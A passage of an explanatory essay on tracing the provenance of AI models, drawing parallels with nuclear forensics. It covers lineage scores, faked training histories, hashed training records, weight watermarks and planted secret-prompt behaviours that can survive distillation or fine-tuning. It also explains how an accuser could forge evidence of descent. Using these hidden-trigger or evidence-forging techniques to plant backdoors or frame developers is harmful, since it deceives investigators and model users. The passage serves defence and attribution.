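Nvidia's own models are no closer to Qwen than average in their weights, but somewhat closer in behaviour. Training on text that Qwen models wrote could explain this, but so could differences between the two catalogues, as Cisco acknowledges. The figures are also averages, which are weak evidence about any one model, since the Qwen share by behaviour ranged from 0 to 54 percent among the models built on Qwen weights.

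Cisco's definition of provenance includes formal distillation but excludes training on synthetic text alone. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer who trains on another model's answers may be doing both. Nuclear analysts have less trouble with definitions, because the sources of a blend are the batches of uranium physically mixed into it.

### False claims of descent

Investigators also have to consider that the accuser may be lying. The lineage score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. A dishonest accuser could download a published model, modify it, claim to have trained the result years earlier, and accuse the publisher of copying.

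Van Adrichem and colleagues made models appear older or newer than they were by editing the weights that link years to verb tenses. A developer can also fake a training order by sorting text according to a rival model's probabilities. In both cases, the evidence comes from the model it is supposed to identify.

The defence is a record made before the dispute. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights on the day training ends and keep the weights secret. If the matter reaches court, the developer reveals the file, and anyone can check it against the hash. A match shows that the developer had those weights on that date, but not that the developer trained them.

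In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose keeping a record of the training itself. At every step, a program on the developer's machines stores a hash of the training text and short codes for the weights before and after the step. Each entry is signed and depends on the previous one, so nobody can later alter or insert an entry unnoticed. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared training method produces the declared result. A verifier who receives the starting weights can confirm that the published model is the end of the chain.

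In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. If the program repeats each step with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that 500 false steps all go undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, but a single false step would go undetected 99 percent of the time. Repeating steps alone therefore protects well against a long stretch of undeclared training but poorly against someone swapping in another model's weights in a single step.

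The practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own computers, and it assumes the developer cannot forge or modify that program. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. A state that wanted to hide a training run might well have the skill to tamper with the program. The record also has to start when training starts, so it cannot help with models that developers have already released.

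The IAEA protects its samples against false evidence by controlling how people handle them. Two inspectors take each set of swipes. One handles the bags, while the other handles the swipes and touches the surface. Both first take swipes from themselves, and the laboratory receives the samples under code numbers that conceal where they came from. For a seized model, hashing the file at seizure and again before each test provides most of the same protection. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the file since the inspectors took it, but not whether somebody altered it earlier.

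### Watermarks and tracers

A developer can also plant a signal in a model before releasing it. In one type of watermark, the owner picks a secret list of plus and minus signs for each bit of a message, applies the signs to a chosen set of weights, and adds up the results. A positive total stands for 1 and a negative total for 0. During training, the owner adjusts the weights until the totals encode the message. The chance that an unrelated model would match a 64-bit message is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

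That probability holds only if the owner chose the signs before seeing the suspect model. Suppose three weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. With the signs plus, plus and minus, the total is −0.1, which stands for 0. An accuser who needs a 1 can reverse all the signs and get 0.1. Someone who picks the signs afterwards can find any message in any model. An owner can rule this out by publishing a hash of the secret signs before releasing the model.

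Another type of watermark is a planted behaviour, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt. It can be tested through a model's outputs, and it might survive even when the original weights do not. Cisco cites research in which specially constructed hidden behaviours passed from teacher to student through distillation, and other research in which they survived fine-tuning. But Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey that found no watermarking scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights.

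Some specialists have proposed the nuclear equivalent, adding a small amount of a tracer to reactor fuel so that laboratories could recognise the fuel if it were stolen. A thief with a chemical plant could remove a tracer made of a different metal, but a rare isotope of uranium would stay in the fuel unless someone diluted or enriched it. However, the isotopes rare enough to serve as a label also make the fuel harder to use. Uranium-232, for instance, has decay products that emit strong gamma rays.

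A tracer is easier to counterfeit than a watermark with a secret key. Anyone who learns which isotope a factory uses, and can obtain some, can add it to other uranium to implicate that factory. A watermark's owner can keep the key secret until a dispute arises, but once the owner reveals it in court, anyone can copy or erase the mark. Each key therefore supports about one accusation, and an owner who may need to make more has to plant several marks with different keys.
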